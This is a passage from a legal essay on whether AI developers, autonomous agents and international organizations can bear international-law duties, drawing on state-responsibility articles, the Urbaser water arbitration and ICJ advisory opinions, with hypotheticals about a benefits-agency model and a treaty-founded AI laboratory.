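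The rulings disagree less about the facts of control than their outcomes suggest. Lin was describing what Anthropic can do after it hands a model over, which is almost nothing. The worry about built-in restrictions is about what the company does before then, since training can make a model refuse an order months later. A buyer may reasonably treat that as a risk. But the 2018 law is about which suppliers the government can trust, and a supplier can be a risk without controlling anything its product does. Under the test in *Nicaragua*, building in a refusal is closer to training a fighter than to directing an operation.

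Michael alleged that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for exceptions to the two bans, but Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. A developer that approved individual strikes would be taking part in particular operations, and a claim that it shared control of them would be much more plausible.

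### Attributing the acts of AI systems to states

Most of the legal literature on attribution and AI concerns weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) describes a hypothetical military base with an automated defense system. One evening, villagers fleeing an attack run toward the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed the warnings. In one version, a commander checks with human sentries, who wrongly confirm the threat, and authorizes the system to fire. In the other, the system fires without waiting for confirmation.

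Boutin would usually attribute both attacks to the state, but for different reasons. In Boutin's view, state responsibility depends on human conduct that helps to cause the breach. The operator's conduct is enough if the operator has real control, but if the system acts by itself, or so fast that the operator's approval is a formality, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it. Boutin sees a difficulty only with possible future systems that evolve beyond human control, because the link to human conduct might then be too weak. Lawyers could treat such a system as itself acting under the state's direction or control, within Article 8. Boutin is uneasy about this solution because it implies that a machine is an independent agent, and would rather keep the focus on humans.

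Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, thinks there is no real difficulty. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules on attribution, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". It is a legal operation. The armed forces are organs of the state, so an attack by them is the state's act, whatever weapon they use. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy is a sufficient cause for a nearly autonomous system, it should be sufficient for a fully autonomous one. Pacholska agrees that the commander's decision keeps the state responsible for existing weapons. For future systems that can change their own rules, Pacholska proposes treating the weapon as a state agent, much like an organ. Pacholska also notes that some scholars would deny attribution for such systems unless the state had direct and effective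 control of the machine.

Gaeta has the better argument about weapons. Lawyers do not ask whether an army had effective control over a shell that drifted off course. If they applied that test to a malfunctioning system, as the International Court of Justice did to the contras, an army could escape responsibility by choosing weapons that it controls badly. Attribution alone does not settle the villagers' case, which also requires a breach of international law. Pacholska points out that some scholars do not regard an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake as a breach of the rule against attacking civilians, but Gaeta thinks it usually is one.

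This reasoning depends on a state organ having used the system. When a criminal gang sends out hacking agents, the agents are the gang's tools, and Article 8 applies to the relationship between the gang and any government behind it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), written by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes legal attribution from technical and political attribution. Tracing an attack to a computer does not show who directed it, and a public accusation proves nothing by itself. The two sides disagreed about how strict the standard of proof should be, especially when a state wants to retaliate. AI agents might make proof easier because somebody has to give them instructions, usually in writing. If a developer hosts the agents and keeps its logs, investigators could find the kind of evidence the judges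 lacked in *Nicaragua*.

Gaeta also discusses an earlier proposal by Alessandro Guarino to recognize autonomous software as a state agent and to require signatures or watermarks in its code. A government that wants to deny an attack would leave the mark out, so the scheme would mainly identify states willing to be identified.

The agent in the test case no longer has an operator. The small private firm that operated it acted on no government's instructions and has since dissolved, so no rule of attribution makes the agent's attack on the hospitals the act of any state. If an intelligence service had launched the agent and then shut down the program, the state would still exist, and on Gaeta's approach it would be difficult for that state to disown the agent. Whether the agent could have duties of its own is a separate question. The state where the agent's servers are located would still have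 to take reasonable care to stop the attack, because that duty does not depend on whose act the attack is.

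## Private bodies that perform public functions

Article 8 covers private people whom a government directs. Governments also hand companies tasks, such as running a prison or supplying a city with water, without directing how they do the work. If a guard in a private prison beats an inmate and no government official ordered or directed it, the state is not responsible for the beating under Article 8.

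Under the function-based test, a private body that does the work of government takes on public duties, whether or not anyone in government controls how it does that work. The idea is appealing because an inmate needs protection from beatings whoever employs the guards. It can support the conclusion that the state stays responsible for what the private body does, which international law accepts. It can also support the conclusion that the private body has international duties of its own, which is much harder to show.

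### Article 5

Under Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a body that is not a state organ counts as an act of the state if the state's law empowers the body to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and the body is acting "in that capacity in the particular instance" (quoted in Viñuales and Hailes 2026, *Article 5*). The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* describes this as a two-part functional test. State ownership is not enough to meet it, and commercial activity does not count as exercising governmental authority.

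The Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. An arrest by the company's officers counts as an act of the state, but a ticket sale does not. Germany stated an early version of this rule before a 1930 conference at The Hague, telling the organizers that if a body polices an area under delegated powers, the rules for state organs apply to it with equal force.

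Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if the body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. This makes Article 5 much more useful to victims than Article 8. An inmate beaten by a guard in a privately run prison has to show only that the law gave the company power over prisoners and that the guard was using that power, not that the government controlled the beating.

The rule exists mainly because a government could otherwise escape its duties by privatizing its prisons. Holding the state responsible prevents this without imposing any duty on the company. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* expressly leaves aside the responsibility of non-state entities. The prison company may owe the inmate damages under domestic law, but Article 5 gives it no international duty. Binding the company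 directly requires another legal source, and the best-known attempt to find one concerned water.

### The Buenos Aires water concession

Argentina's federal government ran the country's water and sewage services until 1980, when it began passing them to the provinces without the money to maintain them. In the 1990s, national and provincial governments turned to foreign companies. One concession covered seven districts of Greater Buenos Aires with about 1.7 million people, most of them poor. Only 35 percent of residents had drinking water service and 13 percent had sewers. A new company called AGBA took over in January 2000, with five-year targets of 74 and 55 percent. Two Spanish shareholders, Urbaser and a water consortium from Bilbao, together held 47 percent of the company.

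Within about eighteen months, AGBA said it could not meet its commitments to expand the network. Argentina's financial crisis then led the government to freeze tariffs, and in July 2006 the Province of Buenos Aires ended the concession. The two shareholders brought a claim against Argentina under its 1991 investment treaty with Spain, before a tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group.

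Argentina counterclaimed, arguing that the shareholders had violated the residents' human right to water by failing to invest. Its largest claim was for $404 million, the investment planned over thirty years minus the $25 million actually made. The tribunal was the first in an investment case to accept jurisdiction over a human rights counterclaim, because the treaty covered disputes "in connection with investments" without limiting who could bring them.

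In ICSID's *Award* (2016), the arbitrators rejected the shareholders' argument that only states can have human rights duties. They reasoned that companies can have international duties because investment treaties already give them international rights. That shows only that a company could have such duties, so the arbitrators looked for an actual one. They relied on Article 30 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which denies any "State, group or person" a right to act to destroy the rights in the Declaration, and on a similar clause in the 1966 covenant on economic and social rights. They reasoned that people can enjoy their rights only if nobody else may disregard them, so public and private parties alike have an obligation "not to engage in activity aimed at destroying such rights".

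The arbitrators then concluded that the shareholders had no international duty to provide water. The right to water obliges states to see that people get it. AGBA had to connect homes only because it had signed a contract, which created duties under domestic law. The shareholders had no international duty to provide water before the concession, and signing the contract could not create one alongside the contractual duty.

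The arbitrators also put much of the burden on the Province. Its regulators had "full legal and effective control" of AGBA's conduct as a concessionaire, yet they had not held it to its early targets. The Province had also refused to sign an agreement that would have put the most urgent works first. Finally, Argentina had not shown that international law would make a company compensate the residents, and the arbitrators thought this alone justified dismissing the counterclaim. Such liability is also one of the conditions Karavias proposed for a direct obligation.

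Neither side won damages. The tribunal found that Argentina had treated the shareholders unfairly when it renegotiated the concession between 2003 and 2005. But according to IISD's *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2018), the tribunal awarded them nothing because the concession had failed mainly through their own lack of investment.

The facts strongly favored the function test. Nobody doubted that bringing water to poor districts was a public task, and AGBA had a legal mandate to do it. The tribunal still refused to derive an international duty from that task. It did accept a duty not to destroy rights, but that duty does not depend on function, because it applies to a shoe shop as much as to a water company.

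### Abstaining and performing

The tribunal called the duty to supply water an "obligation to perform" and contrasted it with an "obligation to abstain", such as a ban on acts that violate human rights. It said that an obligation to abstain can apply immediately to private parties. Human rights lawyers more often call these positive and negative duties, and they apply the same distinction to rebels.

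Guntrip's *Urbaser v Argentina* (2017) criticizes both of the tribunal's negative duties. It argues that the clauses the tribunal relied on cannot support a general duty on companies, because their drafters wanted to stop newly formed fascist groups from using one human right as an excuse for destroying others. An investor relying on an investment treaty is not doing that. Guntrip adds that the "obligation to abstain" seems wider than the duty not to destroy rights, and that the tribunal never said which rights this obligation covers.

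Crow and Lorenzoni Escobar (2017), in *International Corporate Obligations, Human Rights, and the Urbaser Standard*, divide the award into three standards: not aiming to destroy rights, performing, and abstaining. They examine the state of mind that the award requires of a company and conclude that the award does not change companies' position under international law, at least for now. The first standard depends on what the company aims to do. A company that lets its pipes rot to save money does not aim to destroy anyone's right to water, even though its customers may fall ill.

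An older objection is to the distinction itself. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that every basic right requires some people to avoid violating it, others to protect it and others to help those who have lost it, so the rights themselves do not divide neatly into negative and positive ones. A water company, for example, harms people if it pumps contaminated water into their homes. As long as it runs the network, its duty not to harm them requires it to keep testing the water, repairing the filters and paying staff to work at night.

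Even so, the distinction is useful for deciding who has a duty. Everyone can have a duty not to poison a town's water, because everyone can comply at once, but a duty to lay pipes has no effect until it is assigned to someone in particular. Assigning it to whoever performs the public function would be a fairly natural choice. The tribunal instead left the choice to contracts and domestic law.

### Functional sovereignty

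Unlike AGBA, some large technology companies seem to do a government's work without a government mandate. The law professor Frank Pasquale made this argument in LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, written while American cities were competing to host Amazon's second headquarters. In his view, the largest digital firms now set the terms on which other people may trade, as well as taking part in markets themselves. He argued that they also hope to take over more of government's roles, replacing "territorial sovereignty with functional sovereignty". For example, Airbnb could end up regulating room-letting in place of a city's housing inspectors, and star ratings on LinkedIn could replace occupational licenses.

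Amazon's procedure for settling disputes is Pasquale's best example. A buyer cheated by a merchant can go to a small claims court or complain to Amazon. Arbitration clauses and limits on class actions have made the courts less useful, so buyers sensibly choose Amazon, and each one who does adds a little to its power. Amazon took on the courts' work after the state let them decline, rather than driving them out as rebels drive out the police.

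Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that the technology is moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. Of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked in 2022, companies released all but three. Chesterman compares these companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Today's firms lack that economic and military strength, but Chesterman thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

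The East India Company performed public functions, since it governed much of India. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament did not give it a list of duties but ended its rule in 1858 and transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. Chesterman suggests that governments might one day treat the most powerful AI companies in the same way, or break them up as China broke up Alibaba. Both remedies depend on governments, and Chesterman sees little appetite for them at present. Pasquale's remedy is political organization. Neither Chesterman nor Pasquale argues that a company already has international duties because it performs a public function.

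Other writers doubt that technology companies are replacing states at all. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Taggart and Schindler point out that the US government often conscripts technology firms into its rivalry with China. Sam Altman launched Stargate, a $500 billion AI project, at the White House. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, rather than simply fighting over a fixed amount of power. Anthropic obeyed the export control order of June 2026 at once, which supports these doubts.

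Atal, in the same forum, thinks that some technology owners do want to be sovereigns, and that they want territory as well as functions. In 2021, Nevada's governor proposed letting a technology company that bought 78 square miles and invested $1 billion set up its own courts and school districts and collect its own taxes. The governor soon dropped the plan. Had it become law, Article 5 would clearly have covered the company's courts, because a statute would have empowered them to judge people. Any unfair trials they held would have been acts of the United States. Amazon's complaints procedure can affect far more people, but Article 5 does not cover it, because no law gives it governmental authority and functional sovereignty alone is not enough.

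### A benefits agency and its model

Suppose a national benefits agency uses a hosted model to decide disability claims. The model reads the medical reports and recommends a decision, and a caseworker, who has four minutes for each file, confirms it. The developer then updates the model, and refusals of claimants with psychiatric conditions double.

The agency is an organ of the state, so its refusals are the state's acts under Article 4, whoever or whatever drafted them. If the refusals breach the claimants' right to social security, the state is responsible.

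The function test does not extend to the developer. Deciding benefit claims is plainly a public function, but the agency performs it. The developer supplies a tool, which it may also supply to private customers. If a statute lets a private company run the claims office, Article 5 makes the company's refusals acts of the state, but the developer is still only the company's supplier.

The developer would come closer to falling under Article 5 if the law made the model's answer final. Even then, the legislature would probably have empowered the agency to use an automated system, and the agency would still be the body exercising authority. Article 5 would cover the developer only if the law gave the developer itself some of the decision, for example by letting its staff set the score below which a claim fails.

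The update did more to harm the claimants than anything else in the story, but the developer sent it to all its customers for commercial reasons. In the railway example, that is closer to selling tickets than to making arrests. The duty in *Urbaser* would not apply to the update either, because the developer did not aim to deprive anyone of benefits. That duty might apply to a developer that deliberately trained the model to refuse members of one ethnic group.

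Under this outcome, the claimants can still complain about the agency, which chose the model and could have tested the update before relying on it. The case for a direct duty on rebel groups is stronger, because people under rebel rule often have nobody else with the power to protect them. The case for a direct duty on the developer is weaker still if the agency runs its own copy of an open-weight model, since the developer may not know that the agency exists.

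### Usage rules and constitutions

Developers also make rules themselves. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model, and the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Some developers also write a document that describes how the model should behave and train the model to follow it. Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

Pasquale quotes the economist and lawyer Robert Lee Hale, who held that government exists "whenever one person or group can tell others what they must do" and can penalize those who refuse. A usage policy meets this definition, but so do golf club rules and office dress codes. Hale made the definition broad to draw attention to private coercion, and that breadth makes it a poor test for deciding which private rule-makers should have a state's duties.

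A model constitution differs from a law because it shapes what the model does instead of instructing the user, so the user cannot break it. A person who asks for something outside it usually gets a refusal or a softened answer. People can break a law if they accept the consequences, and a court can strike it down, but a user who thinks the model is wrong to refuse a question about abortion or drugs can only rephrase the question or try another company's model. If one model came to answer most of a country's questions, its developer would have more influence over public discussion than most censors have.

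Influence over discussion is not in itself a public function. Newspapers decide what to print, and human rights law mostly protects their choices from the state. A developer that declines to write propaganda exercises a similar freedom. The analogy weakens as the developer's market share grows, because its users have fewer alternatives than newspaper readers do. But that is a problem of dependence, which belongs to the control test.

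Article 5 might apply if a state adopted the developer's rules as its own. For example, if a statute made it an offense to publish anything that a named developer's model had refused to write, the developer would be deciding with legal authority what citizens may say. A government that merely agrees to a usage policy in order to buy a model does not give the developer that authority. The Pentagon showed this when it rejected Anthropic's two bans as unacceptable terms from a supplier.

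Amazon's disputes procedure is a better candidate for a functional duty than any of these documents, because Amazon uses it to decide between two parties claiming the same money. A state could reasonably require Amazon to hear both sides and give reasons. Model developers rarely judge disputes between their users.

### No agreed list

Article 5 does not define governmental authority. According to the Commission's commentary, what counts as governmental beyond a certain limit depends on the particular society, its history and traditions. The state ran Buenos Aires's water supply until 1993, when a consortium led by French companies took over, and a state-owned company took it back in 2006. In Belgium, trade unions pay out unemployment benefits, which many countries would regard as a job for civil servants.

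This vagueness is tolerable in Article 5, because the question arises about one state at a time, and that state's law will usually show what it delegated. It would be a serious defect in a direct duty on a company that sells the same model in a hundred countries. The developer would have public duties when its model is used for benefit claims in one country, but none when it is used for the same task in another. States could agree on a list of public functions, but it would probably be short, because policing and courts would be easy to include, while water, schools and hospitals would reopen old arguments about privatization.

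Some lawmakers avoid the problem by basing duties on a company's size. Chesterman notes that the European Union places extra duties on "very large" online platforms and on companies it calls "gatekeepers". Such a threshold is arbitrary for companies close to it, but a company can tell whether it is above or below.

Public functions are harder to identify in the work of a general-purpose model than in that of AGBA, which supplied water and treated sewage. In a single minute, one model may mark homework, write a birthday poem and recommend refusing a benefit claim. Article 5 can cover a body with mixed activities because its test depends on the capacity in which the body acts in each instance. A railway company can apply that test because it knows when its officers are making an arrest, but a developer often does not know what a request is for and would have to read its customers' work to find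 out.

This difficulty would be smaller if public bodies had to tell a developer when they were using its model to decide people's rights, because the developer could then at least keep that version stable. The duty would depend on what the developer had learned and agreed to, and general-purpose use would no longer trigger it by accident. An agent without an operator might also end up doing public work, for instance if a firm set it to answer a town's benefit claims and then dissolved. The town would still be responsible for the claims, and doing this work would not show that the agent could have duties itself.

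### A sole supplier

A developer meets the function test if the state hands over the whole task. Suppose a small country closes its benefits agency and gives a developer an exclusive twenty-year concession. By statute, the developer's local subsidiary decides all claims and recovers overpayments.

Under Article 5, the subsidiary's decisions are now acts of the state. It is more doubtful that the subsidiary or its parent also has an international duty to claimants. Under the reasoning in *Urbaser*, the duty to pay benefits comes from the statute and the concession. Aatreya takes a different view in *"Private" Breaches of International Law*, drawing on a later Canadian Supreme Court ruling about a mining company. In Aatreya's account, a sole supplier's special position could give it a direct duty to fulfill the right to water, though an ordinary water company would not have one.

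The sole supplier is the right case to choose, because the law has singled out one company and the public cannot go elsewhere. But the Canadian ruling concerned slavery, forced labor and cruel treatment, which everyone must refrain from. A duty to provide a service goes well beyond those prohibitions. Aatreya also accepts that the result in *Urbaser* might have been the same.

A better practical argument for a direct duty is that it would bind a parent company even when only its subsidiary had signed the contract. AGBA eventually became insolvent, and its Spanish shareholders told the tribunal that AGBA had signed the contract and they had not. Guntrip notes that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over matters of Argentine domestic law. When the arbitrators found that any duty to supply water came from the concession, they therefore left Argentina with no claim to bring before them. A developer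 could use the same structure by having a thinly funded subsidiary hold the concession while the parent keeps the model and the money.

The tribunal's reason for leaving the duty with the state is also weaker here. Argentina's regulators could inspect the pipes, and a public company could take over the network when a concession ended. The small country could cancel its concession, but the model might still be on the developer's servers abroad. The country would then have the legal control that the tribunal attributed to the Province, but little practical control.

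IISD concludes that states wanting to place direct obligations on investors should say so explicitly in the investment treaty, and cites the treaty between Morocco and Nigeria as an example. The small country would therefore have to ask the developer's home state to accept such a clause. If the home state refused, the country could still insist that the parent company sign the concession and guarantee the subsidiary's debts. The parent's duty would be only contractual, but a court or arbitrator could enforce it against the parent, which has the money.

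## International organizations and the powers states give them

AGBA got its public task from one government through a concession, while an international organization gets its task from several governments, usually through a treaty. International organizations also have a very different legal position. The World Health Organization (WHO), unlike AGBA, can sign treaties with states and generally cannot be sued in national courts.

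Lawyers usually explain these advantages by function. States create an organization for a purpose, and the purpose determines which powers it needs. This reasoning goes back to the International Court of Justice's 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, which followed the murder of the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte.

### Powers that nobody wrote down

In 1948 an extremist group in Israel assassinated Count Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. Traditionally, when a state failed to protect a foreigner, only the victim's own state could claim reparation. The General Assembly wanted to know whether the UN could bring a claim too, both for its own losses and on the victim's behalf, a question the UN Charter does not address.

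In the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges worked out an answer from the UN's tasks. Their argument was roughly this:

1. States gave the UN certain tasks, which include sending people to dangerous places.
2. The UN cannot do these tasks properly unless it can claim reparation itself. Otherwise 58 or more foreign ministries would have to act together, and UN staff would depend on the protection of their own governments, which could compromise their independence.
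3. States that give an organization a task also give it the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties".
4. So the UN may bring the claim, although the Charter never mentions it.

Lawyers call this kind of power an implied power. The third step depends on what the founding states intended. Nobody had asked them about this particular power, but they would hardly have wanted mediators sent into a war zone without protection.

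The Court concluded that the UN has international legal personality, though it is not a state. A state has every right and duty that international law recognizes, while the UN's rights and duties "must depend upon its purposes and functions". Israel was not yet a UN member, but the Court held that even non-members had to accept the UN's personality, because fifty states, the vast majority at the time, could create an organization with that status.

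### The Alexandria office

The Court said more about duties in 1980. The WHO had run a regional office in Alexandria since 1949, but after Egypt agreed to the Camp David Accords with Israel, other Arab states wanted to move it. In May 1980 a regional committee voted 19 to 1 to move it to Amman, with Egypt opposed, and 17 Arab states then announced a boycott of the Alexandria office. A 1951 agreement between Egypt and the WHO required negotiations and two years' notice before either side could end it. WHO members disagreed about whether these requirements applied to moving the office, and their assembly asked the Court.

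The International Court of Justice (1980) said that international organizations are subjects of international law and must meet "any obligations incumbent upon them under general rules of international law", as well as those under their constitutions and treaties. It was responding to some WHO members who seemed to think that an organization could put its offices wherever it liked. The Court concluded that the WHO and Egypt had to consult each other in good faith, and that any office move had to be orderly and follow reasonable notice.

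Many lawyers rely on that sentence as proof that international law in general binds organizations, but it is weak support. The Court gave no reasons for it, and inferred that organizations are bound from their being subjects of international law, which is the same circular argument from legal personality. The words "any obligations incumbent upon them" could mean all of customary law or only a small part of it. The sentence does not rely on the WHO's function.

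### Daugirdas's case for equal duties

In *How and Why International Law Binds International Organizations*, Daugirdas (2016) argues that international law binds these organizations to the same degree as states. In this theory, peremptory norms always bind them. Custom and general principles of law bind them by default, so an organization's members can agree on different rules among themselves. Treaties bind an organization only if it consents.

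Daugirdas offers two arguments for this, because an organization can look like a tool of its members or like an independent power.

If an international organization is a tool of its member states, they might use it to escape their own duties. States can change customary law among themselves by treaty, but they cannot take away the rights of states outside the treaty, and setting up an organization should not let them do so. Daugirdas's example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which 57 states agreed to found in 2015. Customary law requires an environmental assessment before a project that risks serious harm across a border. The members could excuse the bank from this duty for projects that affect only themselves, but not for a dam that might dry up a non-member's river.

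If the organization is an independent power, the better comparison is with a new state. Customary international law binds a new state from its first day, because otherwise there would be "white spots on the map" where no law applied. Organizations could leave similar gaps, since immunity keeps national authorities out. According to Daugirdas, New York's fire department had inspected the UN headquarters only once since the 1940s. The city needed nine months to get permission for that inspection, which took place in 2007 and found 866 violations. It had almost no means of making the UN fix them, so if international law did not bind the UN either, hardly any law would.

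Neither argument infers duties from an organization's purpose. Daugirdas rejects the idea that an organization's purposes should limit its duties, although the Court's 1949 wording rather suggests it. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) exists to protect intellectual property such as patents and copyrights, so the law of the sea seems irrelevant to it. But if WIPO officials started patrolling the coastal waters of countries that tolerated film piracy, the organization should not be able to escape responsibility by arguing that patrols were never part of its job.

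### Klabbers's doubts

Jan Klabbers, a leading skeptic, thinks lawyers have established far fewer duties for international organizations than they suppose. In *Responsibility as Opportunism* (2022), he reads the Court's "general rules" as the basic rules of how international law works, such as those on treaties and responsibility. If the Court had meant all customary law, it could have said so. Organizations have also joined few treaties, and none except the European Union is a party to any human rights, humanitarian or environmental convention. If customary law rests on the consent of states, it is unclear why it should bind organizations that never consented.

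Klabbers has also argued that it is unfair to bind organizations by custom they have so little chance to shape. That objection would equally exempt new states and armed groups, which custom binds even though they had no say in it. Klabbers's reading of the 1980 sentence is harder to dismiss, because the case concerned the relocation of an office and the Court had no need to decide whether, for example, the customary laws of war bind the UN.

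The UN has avoided that question. In 1972 the Red Cross proposed amending the Geneva Conventions so that the UN could join them. The UN objected that it lacked powers needed to carry out the conventions, such as the power to try soldiers for crimes. Instead, it has ordered its peacekeepers to follow humanitarian law, and in 1999 Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued detailed rules for them. But it has never said whether custom required it to do so, so its practice fits either theory.

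### Why function explains powers better than duties

The 1949 argument for implied powers does not extend to implied duties. The UN needed a right to bring claims to protect its mediators properly, but it can keep the peace without a duty to compensate the people its troops harm, and might save money that way. A duty can even interfere with an organization's work. François Gianviti, a former general counsel of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued that too much short-term attention to economic rights could compromise the IMF's core mission.

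Function does produce some duties, but mostly toward the people whom the organization exists to serve. Klabbers discusses a plan to move a refugee camp in Namibia, which the UN refugee agency ran, to a place called M'Kata. Indigenous communities there were setting up a conservancy to manage the area's natural resources. The agency's mandate gave it obligations concerning the refugees' well-being. In Klabbers's view, it had no firm legal duty to respect the rights of the communities at M'Kata, who were not refugees. (Most of the refugees went home, and the move never took place.)

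This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to apply the function test to AI. The people who most need protection from a dangerous model are often not its users. If an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer, which would put it in much the same position as the people of M'Kata.

The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows that an international organization's function explains its immunity much better than it explains its duties. UN peacekeepers were the most likely source of the epidemic, which made more than 700,000 people ill and killed more than 8,500, according to figures Daugirdas cites. When victims sued the UN in the United States, the American government defended the UN's immunity, and the courts dismissed the case.

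The functional reason for immunity is that if a member's courts could try an organization, that member could gain control over it. A US appeals court gave this reason in 1983 when it dismissed a former employee's harassment suit against the World Bank. The court said immunity protects organizations from "unilateral control by a member nation".

It is much harder to say which international duty the UN breached in Haiti. Klabbers says the legal argument shifted from cholera to procedure. Critics said the UN should have set up an arbitration mechanism, as Section 29 of a 1946 convention on its immunities seems to require. But arbitrators would still have needed a rule to apply. The best one Klabbers finds is a general legal principle against negligence, and the UN could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. It had apparently tested the peacekeepers before sending them.

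Klabbers also doubts that Section 29 binds the UN, which is not a party to the convention. The 1949 opinion supports the victims on this point, because the International Court of Justice described the same convention as creating rights and duties between the UN and each state that signed it. Daugirdas's theory would also help them, since general principles, including any principle against negligence, would bind the UN by default. Even with these arguments, the victims would have needed a court that could hear their claims.

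An organization acquires duties most directly from its function when it takes over a state's work completely. In 1972 the European Court of Justice held that the European Community had inherited its members' obligations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The members had transferred their trade policy to the Community, and their trading partners dealt with the Community instead of with them. Daugirdas accepts this reasoning but thinks such cases are very rare, because members almost always keep the final decision.

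### A company's mission

A frontier developer's charter might say that the company exists to make advanced AI safe and beneficial for all of humanity. That purpose is about as broad as the UN's, and the company may be sincere. The 1949 argument still does not apply, because it depends on states having given the organization its task. The developer's founders wrote their own mission under domestic company law, so there are no founding states whose intentions could imply powers or duties. The company may also be free to rewrite its mission when business changes. The IMF, by contrast, can amend its articles only if three-fifths of its members, holding 85 percent of the votes, accept the change.

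Daugirdas's arguments do not support direct obligations for developers either. States did not create the developer, so they did not create it to get around their own duties. If a government later used it to avoid those duties, the relevant rules would be those on attribution. The developer also answers to the law of every country where it has staff and servers, so it does not operate in a legal gap. Daugirdas distinguishes companies from international organizations on this ground. A developer's home state has the authority to regulate it, even if it does so badly. Anthropic's compliance with the export control order of June 2026 illustrates this authority.

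An agent without an operator looks more like a gap in international law's coverage, but the state where its servers are located can still have them turned off. The comparison with a new state also assumes that the agent can sign agreements and consult its neighbors in good faith.

One recent theory makes the line between international organizations and companies harder to draw. Völkerrechtsblog's *Freeing International Organisations from the Shadow of State-Centred Legal Theory* (2026) reviews a book by Orfeas Chasapis Tassinis, who holds that states and international organizations are both institutions through which communities of people describe themselves, and that customary international law therefore binds both by default. The review questions why large transnational companies with their own policies do not belong in the same class. Chasapis Tassinis distinguishes organizations from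 companies because organizations derive their authority from national communities and represent some aspect of them, but the review questions why that should be decisive.

The answer seems good enough for AI developers. A developer's shareholders and employees may well form a community with elaborate rules, including a constitution for the developer's model, but they have authority only over their own company, and no national community chose them to represent it.

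### A laboratory founded by governments

Suppose five governments sign a treaty founding a joint laboratory to build and test advanced AI models. The treaty gives it a director, a council of member states, a budget and the power to decide who may use its models. The laboratory would do much the same work as a frontier developer, perhaps with staff hired from one. But it would be an international organization, which the International Law Commission defines as a body established by a treaty or other instrument under international law, with its own international personality. An ordinary company would not qualify just because the five governments bought shares in it.

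On Daugirdas's theory, customary international law would bind the laboratory from the start. If its staff used a model to break into hospital networks in a sixth country, that country could accuse the laboratory itself of breaking international law, probably by violating its sovereignty. If a private developer's staff did the same thing with the same model, the company would answer only under domestic law. This result is odd from the hospitals' perspective, because the two attacks have the same effects and the same degree of control behind them, and the legal difference comes entirely from who founded the attacker.

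On Klabbers's theory, the sixth country might find no rule that binds the laboratory and prohibits the attack. The laboratory would have to follow its founding treaty, its agreement with the host state and its own internal rules, none of which has to cover outsiders. The founders could prevent this by writing duties into the treaty, such as testing each model before release and compensating people in non-member countries. They could also have the laboratory adopt internal safety rules, which on Klabbers's account can count as international law. A private developer's safety framework is only company policy unless domestic law gives it some force.

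Even on Daugirdas's theory, customary international law would do little to make the laboratory careful, because it has no settled rule about testing AI models or publishing their weights. The closest rule is the duty of due diligence, but that concerns what states allow on their territory, and the laboratory would have no territory. If criminals attacked the hospitals with a model the laboratory had published, the sixth country would have a much weaker complaint than if the laboratory's staff had carried out the attack.

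The members' own treaties would not fill this gap. Even if all five had joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, it would not bind the laboratory. Daugirdas similarly argues that the covenant on economic and social rights does not bind the IMF, although 164 of the IMF's 189 members were parties to it in 2016. The five governments would remain responsible for their own conduct, including how they voted in the council. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a member would also be responsible if it got around one of its obligations by causing the laboratory to do what the member could not lawfully do itself. But this rule applies only if the member meant to avoid the obligation, which would be hard to prove.

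The sixth country might also refuse to recognize the laboratory and blame the five governments directly. In 1949 the Court relied on the fact that fifty states had founded the UN, and five governments could not make the same claim.

### Immunity and a share in lawmaking

The founders would probably give the laboratory immunity to keep the host state from controlling it. The host's AI inspectors might then need the director's permission to enter, as New York's fire inspectors do at the UN. A private developer in the same state would have to let them in whenever the law required it. The laboratory would have more duties than the company under international law, but domestic law would be much harder to enforce against it. The people it harmed could easily be worse off than people harmed by the company.

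There is reason to be wary of giving companies international status because of their function. Once a developer had that status, its lawyers could cite the June 2026 order and argue that a service used in a hundred countries needs protection from unilateral control. The US appeals court gave nearly the same reason for the World Bank's immunity, and anyone who had used the developer's global function to justify its duties would find the argument hard to reject.

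There are good reasons to doubt that developers with international duties would also gain immunity. The World Bank's immunity protects its member states from one another, and a developer has no member states. Rebels and war criminals also have many international duties and no immunity. But their duties do not depend on any prior status, and neither would those in a treaty that addressed developers directly. Someone who argues that function itself creates the status has no obvious reason to hold that the status brings duties but not immunity.

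If states granted a company some immunity, they could attach conditions. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two men complained that German courts would not hear their employment dispute with the European Space Agency. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity, partly because the men could take their claims to an independent appeals body. The Haitian victims had no comparable body to hear their claims.

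Companies might also ask for a share in lawmaking, relying on Klabbers's argument that whoever must obey custom should help to make it. Chasapis Tassinis's theory already holds that international organizations both obey custom and contribute to it. A company richer than many governments would gain a good deal from such a role. The simplest reply is that armed groups must obey custom but have no role in making it.

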